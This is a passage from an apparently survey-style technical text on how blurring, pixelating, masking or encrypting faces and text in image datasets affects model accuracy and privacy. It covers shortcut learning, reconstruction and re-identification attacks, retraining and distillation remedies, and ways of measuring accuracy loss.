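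This missingness bias is a form of mismatch loss, and retraining with half of the squares removed at random greatly reduced it. Another solution is to use a transformer, which processes an image as separate squares and can skip the masked ones. Skipping them removes the misleading black colour but not the outline of the gap, because the network still receives the position of every remaining square. A transformer trained on masks that differ between classes could therefore still learn the shortcut.

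In medicine, the bias can favour a particular diagnosis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, masked parts of brain scans and found that a transformer increasingly answered "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked images, q(c), and on clean images, p(c):

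bias = sum over classes of q(c) × log(q(c) / p(c))

If a model predicts "healthy" for 50% of clean scans and 80% of masked ones, the bias is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. The measure can miss errors that cancel out, such as when masking wrongly changes equal numbers of predictions in each direction. It can also be positive for a sensible model if the masks cover the tumours.

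Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network. They multiply its output scores by a small matrix and add a constant to each, choosing these numbers so that the prediction on a masked image matches the network's own prediction on the clean one. With two classes, this takes only six numbers. In their medical tests, the correction often worked at least as well as retraining. Fitting it requires pairs of clean and masked images, so the publisher of a privacy-protected dataset would have to do the fitting. The correction cannot recover a tumour that the mask has covered.

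### Telling a shortcut from information loss

On obfuscated test images, the two problems have opposite effects: information loss lowers accuracy, while a shortcut props it up. On clean images they are harder to tell apart, because a network scores badly whether it learned to look for patches or simply never saw what the patches covered. The case for a shortcut has four premises:

1. The masks differ between classes in frequency, position or shape.
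2. The network can recognise the mask in the altered image.
3. In training, the network relies on the mask instead of learning features that it will need later.
4. In use, the masks are absent or no longer go with the same classes.

Rong and colleagues check the first two premises with two tests. One trains a network on the masks alone, and the other trains a network to mark the altered pixels. The fourth premise holds whenever a company uses the model with ordinary cameras. The third is the hardest to establish. Hukkelås and Lindseth rely on it, without testing it, when they suggest that their COCO models learned to associate blur with people. The effect it describes may also contribute to the collapse of person detection after training on hidden bodies.

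A controlled experiment could test the third premise. Two detectors would train on the same photographs with the same 80% of people hidden, but the second detector's photographs would also have patches of the same size and shape on random background. The visible people are the same for both, so if the second detector does better on clean images, the likely reason is that its patches no longer predict people. Some people must stay visible, or the second detector has no better cue to learn, as in the third row of the grey-patch table. Random patches can also improve training in general, so comparing another pair of detectors, trained on clean photographs with and without background patches, should measure that effect separately.

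Researchers can also test for the shortcut without retraining, by pasting grey patches into clean photographs of empty streets and counting how many people the detector reports. A detector that learned the shortcut will report people in the patches, while one that only lacks training on real people will not. Researchers should also run a clean-trained detector on the same photographs, in case missingness bias alone makes it mistake a grey patch for a person.

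## Strength of obfuscation, choice of task and protection gained

A publisher decides how strongly to obfuscate as well as what to hide. Heavier blur or coarser pixelation should protect people better but lower accuracy more. How accuracy changes with strength depends on the obfuscation method and the task. Ranke and colleagues plotted this relationship for several methods. At each strength, they trained a network from scratch on the altered images and used its score as a measure of learnability. They altered the entire image, so the accuracy losses they measured are much larger than those from hiding faces alone.

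### Heavy blur and three tasks

The first task was to classify photographs of animals into 15 classes with a ResNet-34. Accuracy was 87.0% on clean images and 57.1% with a blur of σ = 70 pixels, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The images were 416 pixels wide, so this blur leaves little except broad patches of colour. By the stripe formula given earlier, a pattern with a wavelength equal to the image width keeps about 57% of its contrast, one with half that wavelength keeps 11%, and one with a quarter of it keeps 0.01%.

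To compare tasks that use different scales, Ranke and colleagues convert each score to

u = (score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

so that 1 means as good as with clean images and 0 means no better than guessing. For the heaviest blur, u = (57.1 − 6.7) / (87.0 − 6.7), or about 0.63.

A second operator shuffles the pixels within each block into a new random order every time, which keeps the colours but destroys their arrangement. When one block covered the whole picture, accuracy was 27.75% (u = 0.26), so the mix of colours alone lets a network do four times as well as guessing.

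In the angle task, a small network receives two copies of a photograph, each rotated by a random angle and then obfuscated, and estimates the angle between them. The average error was 2.48° on clean images, compared with 90° for guessing. Blur made little difference until it was very strong, and mild blur helped slightly, because the coarse layout of a picture is enough to show which way up it is. Shuffling the whole picture raised the error almost to the level of guessing, although networks could still classify shuffled images to some extent. The effect of obfuscation on classification is therefore not a reliable guide to its effect on other tasks, since blur harmed classification more than angle prediction and shuffling harmed it less.

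The third task was a jigsaw puzzle, in which a network had to put 16, 36 or 64 shuffled pieces of a picture back in place. Random shuffling within blocks at least as large as the pieces reduced performance almost to chance, because the edges of neighbouring pieces no longer matched. Smaller blocks preserved some of the information about which edges matched.

The two extra tasks are meant as substitutes that take less compute than training a full detector or pose model at every strength. Ranke and colleagues have not yet tested whether these tasks predict the results of such models, and they trained only one network per setting. Their main point still fits the earlier results, in which blurring faces hardly affected ImageNet classification but clearly harmed pose estimation on COCO.

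### Scrambled and encrypted images

Learnable image encryption is meant to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and protection. It scrambles a picture with a secret key so that people cannot recognise it but a network can still learn from it. A typical scheme divides the image into blocks and shuffles the pixels inside them, swaps colour channels, inverts brightness, or rotates and moves entire blocks. Anyone with the key can undo these steps.

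Ranke and colleagues trained networks on scrambled images without giving the networks the key. Swapping colours, inverting brightness and rotating blocks reduced classification accuracy only a little at most block sizes. Shuffling pixels reduced accuracy more when the blocks were large, while moving blocks reduced it more when the blocks were small, because large blocks preserve more of the layout. A scheme that combined pixel shuffling with moving blocks gave comparatively low accuracy at every block size.

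Networks could solve jigsaw puzzles made from pixel-shuffled images as long as the key stayed the same, but performance fell towards chance when the test images used a different key. Ranke and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on regularities introduced by the key, such as cues to a block's position, rather than on the natural fit between pieces. They point out that random shuffling without a fixed key made the puzzles much harder. But a network that had learned to undo the scrambling would also fail with a new key, so the test does not show whether the networks used those regularities or unscrambled the images.

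A transformer can undo some kinds of scrambling in its first layer. For each square patch of the image, this layer multiplies the pixel values by weights and adds up the results. If the pixels 10, 20 and 30 have weights 2, 0 and 1, the sum is 50. Reordering the pixels to 30, 10 and 20 and the weights to 1, 2 and 0 gives 50 again. Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models*, applied this idea to a detector that had been trained on clean COCO images:

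| Test images | First-layer weights | AP |
|---|---|---|
| clean | original | 51.4 |
| scrambled | original | 0.04 |
| scrambled | reordered with the same key | 50.1 |

Almost all the loss in the second row is mismatch loss, since reordering the weights recovers it without retraining. Sueyoshi and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.3 points to JPEG compression.

Transformers can also learn from scrambled training images. *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on scrambled CIFAR-10 images, using the same key for training and testing and scrambling blocks the same size as the network's patches. Accuracy on the scrambled images was good when all the weights were adjusted, and higher with a method that adjusted only 0.71 million parameters, about 0.8% as many as full fine-tuning.

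An image that people cannot recognise is not necessarily secure. Chang (2020), in *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, broke two learnable encryption schemes, including one that Ranke and colleagues test. *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2023) found that encrypted images are vulnerable if the attacker knows the algorithm, and noted that earlier attacks had failed when the scheme also moved the blocks around. *Block Scrambling Image Encryption Used in Combination with Data Augmentation* (2021) reports that moving the blocks makes networks less accurate. Jigsaw solvers can also help an attacker reorder the blocks, so a high jigsaw score may indicate a privacy risk as well as usefulness.

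*Bit-ViP* (Tanwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also notes that strongly scrambled images are hard to train on, while blurred images work well for training but are vulnerable to reconstruction. As a compromise, it proposes adding limited noise to each block of the image. Its security claim does not cover attackers who use a generative model to produce a plausible version of the original, which is a serious gap now that such models are widely available.

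### Hiding some or all of the text in a document

Strength can also mean the share of private regions that a publisher hides. In *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval*, Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher pixelated, blurred or masked out a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the text regions in RVL-CDIP, a collection of about 400,000 scanned documents. They used DINOv2 for two tasks.

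In the retrieval task, the network must find documents similar to a query. The correct results are the top 5% of documents that the clean-trained network retrieves when nothing is hidden, so the score, mean average precision (AP) over all queries, measures how well the original results are preserved. In the classification task, a document's type is decided by a vote among its nearest neighbours, the documents whose representations in the network are most similar to its own.

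The retrieval columns below are for the network trained on clean data and tested with clean queries. The classification columns give the accuracy, in percent, of networks trained only on obfuscated documents.

| Text hidden | Retrieval, pixelation | Retrieval, blur | Retrieval, masking-out | Classification, pixelation | Classification, blur | Classification, masking-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
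| 25% | 71.5 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 57.7 |
| 50% | 51.7 | 71.6 | 37.5 | 58.2 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| 75% | 41.0 | 59.5 | 31.4 | 53.2 | 57.3 | 56.5 |
| 100% | 34.6 | 50.5 | 28.0 | 54.4 | 52.5 | 61.9 |

Retrieval gets worse each time more of the text is hidden, whichever operator hides it, but classification accuracy does not always fall. With masking-out, it was 56.5% when three quarters of the text was hidden and 61.9% when all of it was.

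Chen and colleagues tried four ways of training the network with each of the three operators. Hiding all the text instead of 75% of it raised classification accuracy in six of these twelve cases, including all four with masking-out. Hiding more text was not generally better, however, since accuracy was higher with all the text hidden than with a quarter of it hidden in only one case, the masking-out column above.

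They suggest that partial obfuscation may make documents visually inconsistent, while hiding everything may restore a coherent structure. As evidence that layout matters, they present attention maps, which highlight the regions a network gives most weight, for a single scientific paper. The network trained on clean images gave more weight to the white space than to the text. This makes it plausible that covering the text does limited harm, but the maps do not compare partly and fully hidden documents.

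The boxes may also help. When every text region is black, the boxes accurately show the page's layout, which can distinguish a letter from a form. When a random quarter of the text is still visible, the layout they show has random gaps. One test would be to hide 75% of the text in the same part of every page. If accuracy recovered, the randomness would be the likely cause of the loss. Repeated training runs would also help, because Chen and colleagues report none. With 40,000 test documents, the choice of documents alone should shift accuracy by only about half a point.

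Few publishers need to hide all the text in a document. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) hid only personal details in RVL-CDIP documents, using black boxes, white boxes or synthetic text. None of the three methods changed the predicted label of any document tested, although the classifier's confidence shifted noticeably for eleven documents.

### Recognising people in obfuscated images

The accuracy of a classifier on obfuscated images can measure either usefulness or a failure of privacy, depending on the labels. High accuracy is good when the labels are kinds of animal, but when they are people's names, it means that the obfuscation has not protected those people.

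McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, showed this with the fairly simple networks of the time. They pixelated images, trained a network on them with the correct labels and tested it on other images pixelated in the same way. The table compares recognising objects in CIFAR-10 with identifying which of 530 celebrities an image shows. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time for the objects and 0.19% of the time for the celebrities.

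| Width of each block | Objects | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| no pixelation | 89.6% | 75.5% |
| 2 pixels | 81.8% | 71.5% |
| 4 pixels | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| 8 pixels | 54.0% | 65.3% |
| 16 pixels | 31.8% | 57.6% |

Blocks of 16 pixels reduce the small CIFAR-10 images to a 2 by 2 grid but the celebrity portraits to a 14 by 14 grid, which explains much of the difference between the columns. Publishers therefore learn little from a block width in pixels unless they compare it with the size of the face.

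Even a coarser grid did not protect people in a smaller group. McPherson and colleagues reduced portraits of 40 people to about 6 by 7 blocks each, and the network still identified the person in 96% of test portraits, compared with 95% when the portraits were clean. There were only 80 test portraits, so the difference is a single photograph. YouTube's face-blurring tool gave more protection, reducing accuracy to 58%, but guessing would have given 2.5%.

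McPherson and colleagues (2016) could not identify the blurred faces by eye and suggested that human judgement may no longer be the right standard for privacy, but they did not test this formally. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) later did, by asking 98 people whether an obfuscated photograph and a clear one showed the same person. Face-recognition software, given images that another network had first tried to restore, generally did better than the participants. For most obfuscation methods, however, the software's and participants' F1 scores were within 0.15 of each other, a smaller gap than the 2016 anecdote suggests.

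In their main experiment, Todt and colleagues tested 15 face obfuscation methods on images of 300 celebrities. They tried to restore the obfuscated images, then ran face recognition on the results. Eleven methods were at least partly reversible, including blur, pixelation and DP-Pix. Methods that replace the face with a synthetic one or average it with nine similar faces gave better protection. For these, recognition after restoration never exceeded 15%, though this is well above the 0.3% expected from guessing.

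DP-Pix comes with a mathematical guarantee, but Todt and colleagues tested it with little noise, which may help explain the result. They set ε = 5 with blocks of 12 × 12 pixels and m = 16, which by Fan's formula gives a noise scale of 255 × 16 / (144 × 5), or about 6 grey levels out of 255. The guarantee also applies to images that differ in at most 16 pixels, whereas portraits of two people usually differ in thousands. Todt and colleagues also had to adapt the method to colour images, which may have weakened it.

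### Reversing blur and pixelation

In the work described earlier for its accuracy results, Mahloujifar and colleagues also tested how well each operator hides private information. For ethical reasons, they used handwritten digits, house numbers and number plates instead of faces. In one test, software tried to reconstruct the original image, and a network trained on clear images then read the result. In a second test, they trained a network directly on obfuscated images, as McPherson and colleagues had done. These are the shares of house-number digits that the networks read correctly:

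| Operator | Before reconstruction | After reconstruction | Network trained on obfuscated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet strength | 56.8% | 84.2% | 84% |
| Gaussian blur, stronger | 29.6% | 55.4% | 72% |
| pixelation, 4 × 4 | 25.9% | 25.9% | 55.1% |
| DP-Pix, 4 × 4 | 21.1% | 25.9% | 49.2% |
| pixelation, 2 × 2 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| pixelation, 1 × 1 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |

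The same network correctly classifies 94.5% of clear digits, so reconstruction undid most of the damage from blur at the strength used for ImageNet. It did not help with pixelation, because many different originals produce the same blocks and the right one cannot be determined from them. A score of 19.6% is about what a network would get by always answering "1", the most common digit.

The table shows that stronger blur was harder to reverse but still far from safe. This only partly supports the argument in *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) that strong Gaussian blur effectively removes the details of a face permanently. The reconstruction assumed an attacker who knows exactly which software and settings the publisher used. This is a demanding condition, though some publishers release their obfuscation code with the data.

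For number plates, reconstruction raised the share of characters read correctly from 35% to 88% with one blur and from 26% to 60% with a stronger one. Both blurs were much weaker, relative to image size, than those used on the digits. The figures show the risk of light blur but cannot be applied to plates blurred at ImageNet strength.

Pixelation may still reveal what an image shows even if nobody can reverse it. A network trained on 4 × 4 pixelated images correctly identified 55% of the house-number digits and 84% of the handwritten ones. Telling ten digits apart is much easier than finding one face among millions, so a 4 × 4 grid may be enough to protect a stranger in a street scene. The experiment with 40 people shows that the grid is riskier when an attacker has a short list of candidates, such as the employees of one company.

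### Which operators are worth using

An operator is dominated if another offers at least as much accuracy and protection and is clearly better on one of them. For hiding faces in a classification dataset, 1 × 1 pixelation dominates Gaussian blur at the usual strength, because it reveals far less in the tests on digits and networks trained with it lost no more accuracy on ImageNet. DP-Pix on a 4 × 4 grid is dominated for the same reason. Both conclusions are provisional because tests on real faces are missing.

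This argument depends on the large differences in protection, because the differences in ImageNet accuracy are too small to rank the operators. Choosing between 1 × 1 pixelation and a black box therefore has no measurable effect on ImageNet accuracy. The black box has a small advantage because it also hides the average colour of the face.

For finding people and estimating their poses, the choice of operator matters more. In Hukkelås and Lindseth's COCO experiments, synthetic faces reduced keypoint AP by less than half as much as blur did. Synthetic faces also resisted recognition better in tests by Todt and colleagues, so here too blur is worse on both accuracy and protection. Masking-out reduces accuracy more than synthetic faces do, but it protects identity better. In a comparison by Stenger and colleagues (2024), summarised by Chen and colleagues, masking-out gave the strongest protection,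 while faces replaced by DeepPrivacy2 were 22 times as likely to be re-identified as they would be by random guessing.

*How Private is Private?* (2026) compared 12 methods that alter or replace faces and found that no family of methods was best for both privacy and usefulness. CIAGAN, which replaces the entire face, scored 0.45 out of 1 for privacy but only 0.08 for preserving the positions of facial features. Adv-Makeup, which adds make-up designed to confuse face recognition, kept the picture almost intact but scored only 0.01 for privacy, so it is unsuitable for a publisher who needs anonymity.

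It is unclear which obfuscation method best preserves retrieval on documents, because the results differ between datasets. Blur did best on RVL-CDIP when all the text was hidden. On a police collection of identity documents, where Chen and colleagues also hid faces and barcodes, pixelation scored 65.7, blur 50.8 and masking-out 43.2. They did not test whether anyone could still read the hidden text, so blur's lead on RVL-CDIP may come partly from words a machine can still read.

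## What retraining on altered images recovers and what it does not transfer to

Retraining recovers accuracy by changing which parts of an image a network relies on. The retrained classifier of skiers and cyclists used the background when a black box covered the face. Blur erases fine texture such as fur but leaves outlines and colours, so a network trained on blurred photographs has to rely more on those. How much accuracy returns depends on how much useful evidence survives the alteration. The new cues suit only the alteration used in training, and a different one may destroy them.

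### Fine-tuning on blurred photographs

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) measured how much accuracy retraining recovers in VGG-16, a standard network of the time. They blurred entire ImageNet photographs to imitate defocus, which spreads each point over a disk; a moving subject, which smears it along a straight line; and camera shake, which smears it along an irregular path. They then took a network already trained on sharp images and fine-tuned it for three passes through the training set, using different mixtures of sharp and blurred images. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent.

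| Test images | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on sharp and defocused | Fine-tuned on heavy defocus only | Fine-tuned on sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| heavy defocus | 61.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
| horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Heavy defocus lowered the original network's accuracy by 30 points. Fine-tuning on a mixture of sharp pictures and pictures defocused at four strengths lowered accuracy on sharp pictures by only 0.3 points and recovered 26 of the 30 points, so most of the original loss was mismatch loss.

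Leaving sharp pictures out of training raised accuracy on heavy defocus by another 1.4 points, but accuracy on sharp pictures fell to 16.1%. The network had adapted so closely to blur that it misclassified most pictures with ordinary detail. Missing information cannot explain the drop, because a sharp picture contains everything in its blurred copy.

Fine-tuning on camera-shake blur raised accuracy on images with horizontal motion blur by 5 points, while fine-tuning on defocus blur lowered it by almost 3. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because defocus removes detail in every direction, while linear motion removes it in only one.

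They also compared the network's internal responses to a sharp picture and its blurred copy. In the original network, the responses differed at every layer they examined. After mixed fine-tuning, they still differed in the early layers but were similar near the end, so the network seems to learn combinations of features that both versions trigger. Sharpening the pictures first had no advantage over fine-tuning. The original network scored 87.0% on pictures sharpened by software that was given the exact blur and took about four minutes per picture, while the fine-tuned network scored 87.2% on the same pictures without sharpening.

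Retraining recovered less when the task was to outline objects. With heavy defocus, the average overlap between predicted and true outlines (IoU) fell from 70.0% to 23.1%, and fine-tuning raised it to only 43.0%. Blur smears the boundaries that this task depends on. Fine-tuning also lowered IoU on sharp pictures by 1.8 points.

### Distortions that a network has not seen

Two years later, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared networks with people on pictures from 16 everyday categories. Volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose a category. Networks trained on clean images did worse than the volunteers on most of the twelve distortions tested.

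The team then trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network beat the volunteers by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on, but often failed on others. For example, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Yet a network trained on one scored close to the 6.25% expected from guessing on the other.

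Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight distortions at once. The networks did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on a ninth left out of training, while a network trained only on that distortion scored over 70% on it. They conclude that training on distorted images is not enough, because nobody can train on every possible distortion.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that noise can transfer after all, if the training includes clean pictures. Their procedure has four steps:

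1. Start with a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet pictures.
2. Leave half of the pictures in each training batch clean.
3. Add an independent random number to every pixel value in the other half, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
4. Continue training with the usual labels.

They tested the trained network on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths. The last column below omits the noise types because the network had been trained on noisy images.

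| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| learned noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Learned noise comes from a second network, which trains against the classifier to find the kind of noise that misleads it most. AugMix, an earlier method, combines several chains of simple edits to each picture.

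Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiments used much stronger noise. Leaving half of each batch without noise also seems to matter. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that training with Gaussian noise made networks worse on weather and digital distortions, and recommends adding noise to only half of each batch as a simple fix.

The transfer is still small. Outside the noise types, distortion cost the ordinary network 34 points, and Gaussian noise training recovered about 5 of them. Fine-tuning on the right kind of blur recovered 26 points out of 30. A publisher who switches from blurring faces to covering them with boxes should therefore not assume that a network trained on the old version will cope with the new one. (Noise training is also the basis of one type of certificate, which "Guarantees for a single altered image"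 explains.)

### Random masks and masks on faces

Hiding random parts of clean training pictures can make a network more accurate on clean test pictures. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, place a blank square at a new random position in every picture on each pass through the data. For CIFAR-10, the square is 16 by 16 pixels and the pictures are 32 by 32, so the square covers a quarter of the picture if it fits inside, but only a sixteenth if its centre is in a corner. Letting the square extend over the edge was essential for good results, apparently because the network needs some pictures that are mostly visible. Leaving half of the pictures untouched instead worked about as well.

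*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) also varies the size and shape of the erased rectangle. The method leaves each picture unchanged with a probability of 50%. Otherwise it randomly picks an area between 2% and 40% of the picture and a ratio of height to width, then looks for a position where the rectangle fits. For example, with an area of 20% and a ratio of 0.5, the rectangle in a CIFAR-10 picture is about 10 pixels high and 20 wide. Filling the rectangle with random values or the average colour worked better than filling it with black or white.

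Both methods raised a large network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures to 96.9%, from 96.1% in DeVries and Taylor's study and 96.2% in Zhong and colleagues' study. Zhong and colleagues also report much better accuracy on test pictures with random parts covered. As DeVries and Taylor enlarged the masked square, accuracy rose to a peak and eventually fell below that of ordinary training.

In masked pretraining, the developer hides part of a picture, trains the network without labels to reconstruct the missing pixels from the rest, and then fine-tunes it on a labelled task. DeVries and Taylor describe two early versions. Denoising auto-encoders fill in scattered pixels, while context encoders fill in larger regions, which requires a better understanding of the whole scene. Both need the original pixels as the correct answer, so if a publisher has already blurred the faces, the network can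 only learn to reconstruct the blurred versions.

Masks on faces can help a classifier predict an image's label because faces are more common in some categories than in others. Yang and colleagues found faces in 97.5% of ImageNet's bridegroom pictures but only 0.1% of those of the rock beauty, a tropical fish. Random masks are equally common in every category, so their presence doesn't help predict the label.

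Random masks also change position between passes. Zhong and colleagues trained for 300 passes, so each picture appeared intact about 150 times and with various parts missing the rest of the time. In a face-blurred dataset, the same faces are missing on every pass. Random masking trains a network to classify without a feature that is visible on other passes, while face obfuscation may prevent it from learning the feature at all.

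DeVries and Taylor first tried hiding the regions to which the network responded most strongly. This worked as well as hiding random squares, so hiding important regions does not necessarily reduce accuracy. But they recalculated the regions on every pass through the training data, and the clean images remained available.

### Adding clean images or a teacher

The simplest remedy is to mix in clean images of whatever the publisher has hidden, for example photographs of people who have given consent. The results with blur and noise suggest this would protect accuracy on clean images, but those experiments had clean versions of the entire training set, so they do not show how few clean images would be enough.

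A data owner who cannot release any clean images may still be able to get a useful model trained on obfuscated ones. Raynal and colleagues add noise to two photographs, take a weighted average of them, and keep the label of the one with more weight. Models trained on images obfuscated enough to hide their contents from people were only a few percentage points less accurate than models trained on the originals.

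If the developer has clean images but the finished model will receive only obfuscated ones, a teacher network can help. Tomei (2022), in *Deep video understanding for human actions, multimedia and computing*, applied this to Kinetics-400, a collection of about 240,000 training videos of 400 human actions. The method works as follows:

1. Train a teacher network on clean videos.
2. Show the teacher a clean video, and show a student network of the same design the version with blurred faces or bodies.
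3. Adjust the student so that it predicts the correct label and also matches the probabilities the teacher gives to all 400 actions.
4. Use only the student afterwards, on obfuscated videos.

The student minimises

```
loss = cross-entropy(label, student) + λ × KL(teacher, student)
```

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives the correct label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of this second term. For the KL comparison, both networks divide their raw scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities. Suppose harmonica and recorder playing were the only two actions, and the teacher scored them 10 and 5. Dividing by 5 would change the teacher's probabilities from 99.3% and 0.7% to 73% and 27%, giving the student a much clearer signal that the two actions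 look alike.

A further term makes the student's outputs for any two videos about as far apart as the teacher's. The last column below shows results with this term. All figures are top-1 accuracy on test videos that hide the part named in each row.

| Hidden | Trained on clean videos | Retrained on obfuscated videos | Retrained with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 69.2% | – | 70.4% |
| faces | 67.2% | 68.6% | 70.4% |
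| bodies | 56.5% | 65.7% | 68.5% |

Ordinary retraining recovered 9.2 of the 12.7 points lost from blurring bodies, even though the action was blurred. The teacher raised accuracy further, but it also added 1.2 points on unblurred videos. A fair comparison therefore uses a teacher for both blurred and unblurred videos, which reduces the loss from blurring bodies from 3.5 points to 1.9. The loss from blurring faces disappears, which supports the conclusion in Tomei (2021), *Estimating (and Fixing) the Effect of Face Obfuscation in Video Recognition*, that the method can fully eliminate it. Without the further term, blurring faces still loses 0.3 points, which is too small to matter with about 20,000 test videos.

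The students saw only obfuscated videos in these tests, so the results do not show how well they would do with an ordinary camera. Someone also needs the clean videos to train the teacher, but a publisher could do this privately and release the teacher's probabilities with the obfuscated data. Tomei argues that nobody could realistically recover private details from these probabilities, but does not test this with an attack.

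Training a student network to match a teacher's output probabilities works best when there are many categories. *Teacher-Student Training and Triplet Loss for Facial Expression Recognition under Occlusion* (2020) used this method to recognise expressions from the lower half of the face, with a teacher that saw the whole face. For age and gender, the follow-up study *Teacher-Student Training and Triplet Loss* (2021) instead trained the student to match the teacher's internal features. A teacher with only one or two output numbers gives the student little information through them.

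### Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

There is an argument that a network cannot become robust without losing accuracy on clean images. Under this argument, a robust classifier gives the same answer whether or not someone has altered a cue, so it cannot use that cue, and it loses accuracy on clean images if the cue is helpful there. For example, if a classifier that tells skiers from cyclists ignored goggles, its accuracy on clean images would drop from 95% to 80%.

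This requirement is too strict for a robust classifier when the alteration is visible, because a classifier that relies on the background only when it detects a black box keeps its 95% accuracy on clean images. The argument is much stronger for alterations that the classifier cannot detect, such as realistic replacement or adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes calculated to cause a wrong prediction.

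The evidence mostly fits this distinction. In a comparison by Rusak and colleagues, adversarial training, which trains a network on such perturbations, gave 60.5% accuracy on clean images, against 75.2% for an ordinary network. Training with Gaussian noise lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, and AugMix raised it by 1.4. Fine-tuning on sharp and moderately defocused pictures raised top-5 accuracy on sharp ones from 90.9% to 91.4%. Visible alterations can still reduce accuracy in practice, as the segmentation results show, but these experiments give no sign that the loss is unavoidable.

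Studies disagree about whether adversarial training helps with ordinary distortions. Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, while *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* found an improvement on every type of distortion. The results may differ because the first comes from training that limits the change to any single pixel, and the second from training that limits the overall change to the image.

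A broader version of the argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorem. As Geirhos and colleagues summarise it, doing better on some inputs means doing worse on others. They reply that distorted photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, so a classifier can do better on all of them and worse on other inputs. People's ability to recognise objects under many distortions shows that good performance on all of them is possible.

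### Large models trained on web images

Large models have since become much more robust, partly because their training images contain many distortions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that LAION, a huge collection of web images, contains blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it has seen such pictures before.

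The study tested 19 people and 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both since replaced by newer systems), on six artificial distortions designed to be unlikely to appear on the web. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, reversing the 2018 result. Some of the improvement must therefore come from better generalisation, not just from having seen the same distortions in training.

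New distortions can still cause large losses. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer, pretrained on two billion web images, on the exact distortions in the test:

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| stickers (assorted image patches cover the picture) | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| mosaic (small pictures of similar colour replace each tile) | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
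| overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| checkerboard of light and dark cells | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| none | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Retraining on the right distortion is thus still very effective, and here it cost 0.6 points on clean images. The stickers and shapes are the closest to partial obfuscation, since they cover some regions and leave others intact. But they fall on any part of the picture and are often much larger than a face, so the scores say little about the size of the loss from hidden faces. ("Assumptions about the shift that fail in practice" discusses whether artificial distortions predict natural ones.)

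Research on transfer from one distortion to another still relies on older networks. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), which compares the errors of people and machines, uses the 2018 test images and ResNet-50 networks trained on single distortions. The DINOv2 experiments on celebrity portraits suggest that it is safer to adapt a large model to the specific operator used to obfuscate the faces it will process.

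## Measuring the drop with labels and estimating it without them

Hiding faces often lowers a classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and two training runs on identical images can differ by nearly as much. Measuring such a small loss requires a controlled experiment and an estimate of its error. If the images a model is used on have no labels, developers can only estimate its accuracy, and every estimation method relies on an assumption about how those images differ from the labelled ones.

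### A paired comparison

A sound experiment changes only the images and keeps the network architecture and training budget the same. In the ImageNet study by Yang and colleagues, every network trained for 90 passes in batches of 256 images, whether the faces were clear, blurred or covered. Settings previously tuned on clean images may still favour clean training slightly. Researchers can avoid this by tuning each version separately with equal computing power, using images outside the test set.

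The researchers should also state which of the four train/test combinations they used, repeat each training run with several random seeds (starting points), and save every network's answer to every test image. The saved answers allow a paired comparison, which counts only the images on which the two networks differ in being right or wrong. Let b be the share of test images that only the clean-trained network gets right, c the share that only the other network gets right, and n the number of images. Then

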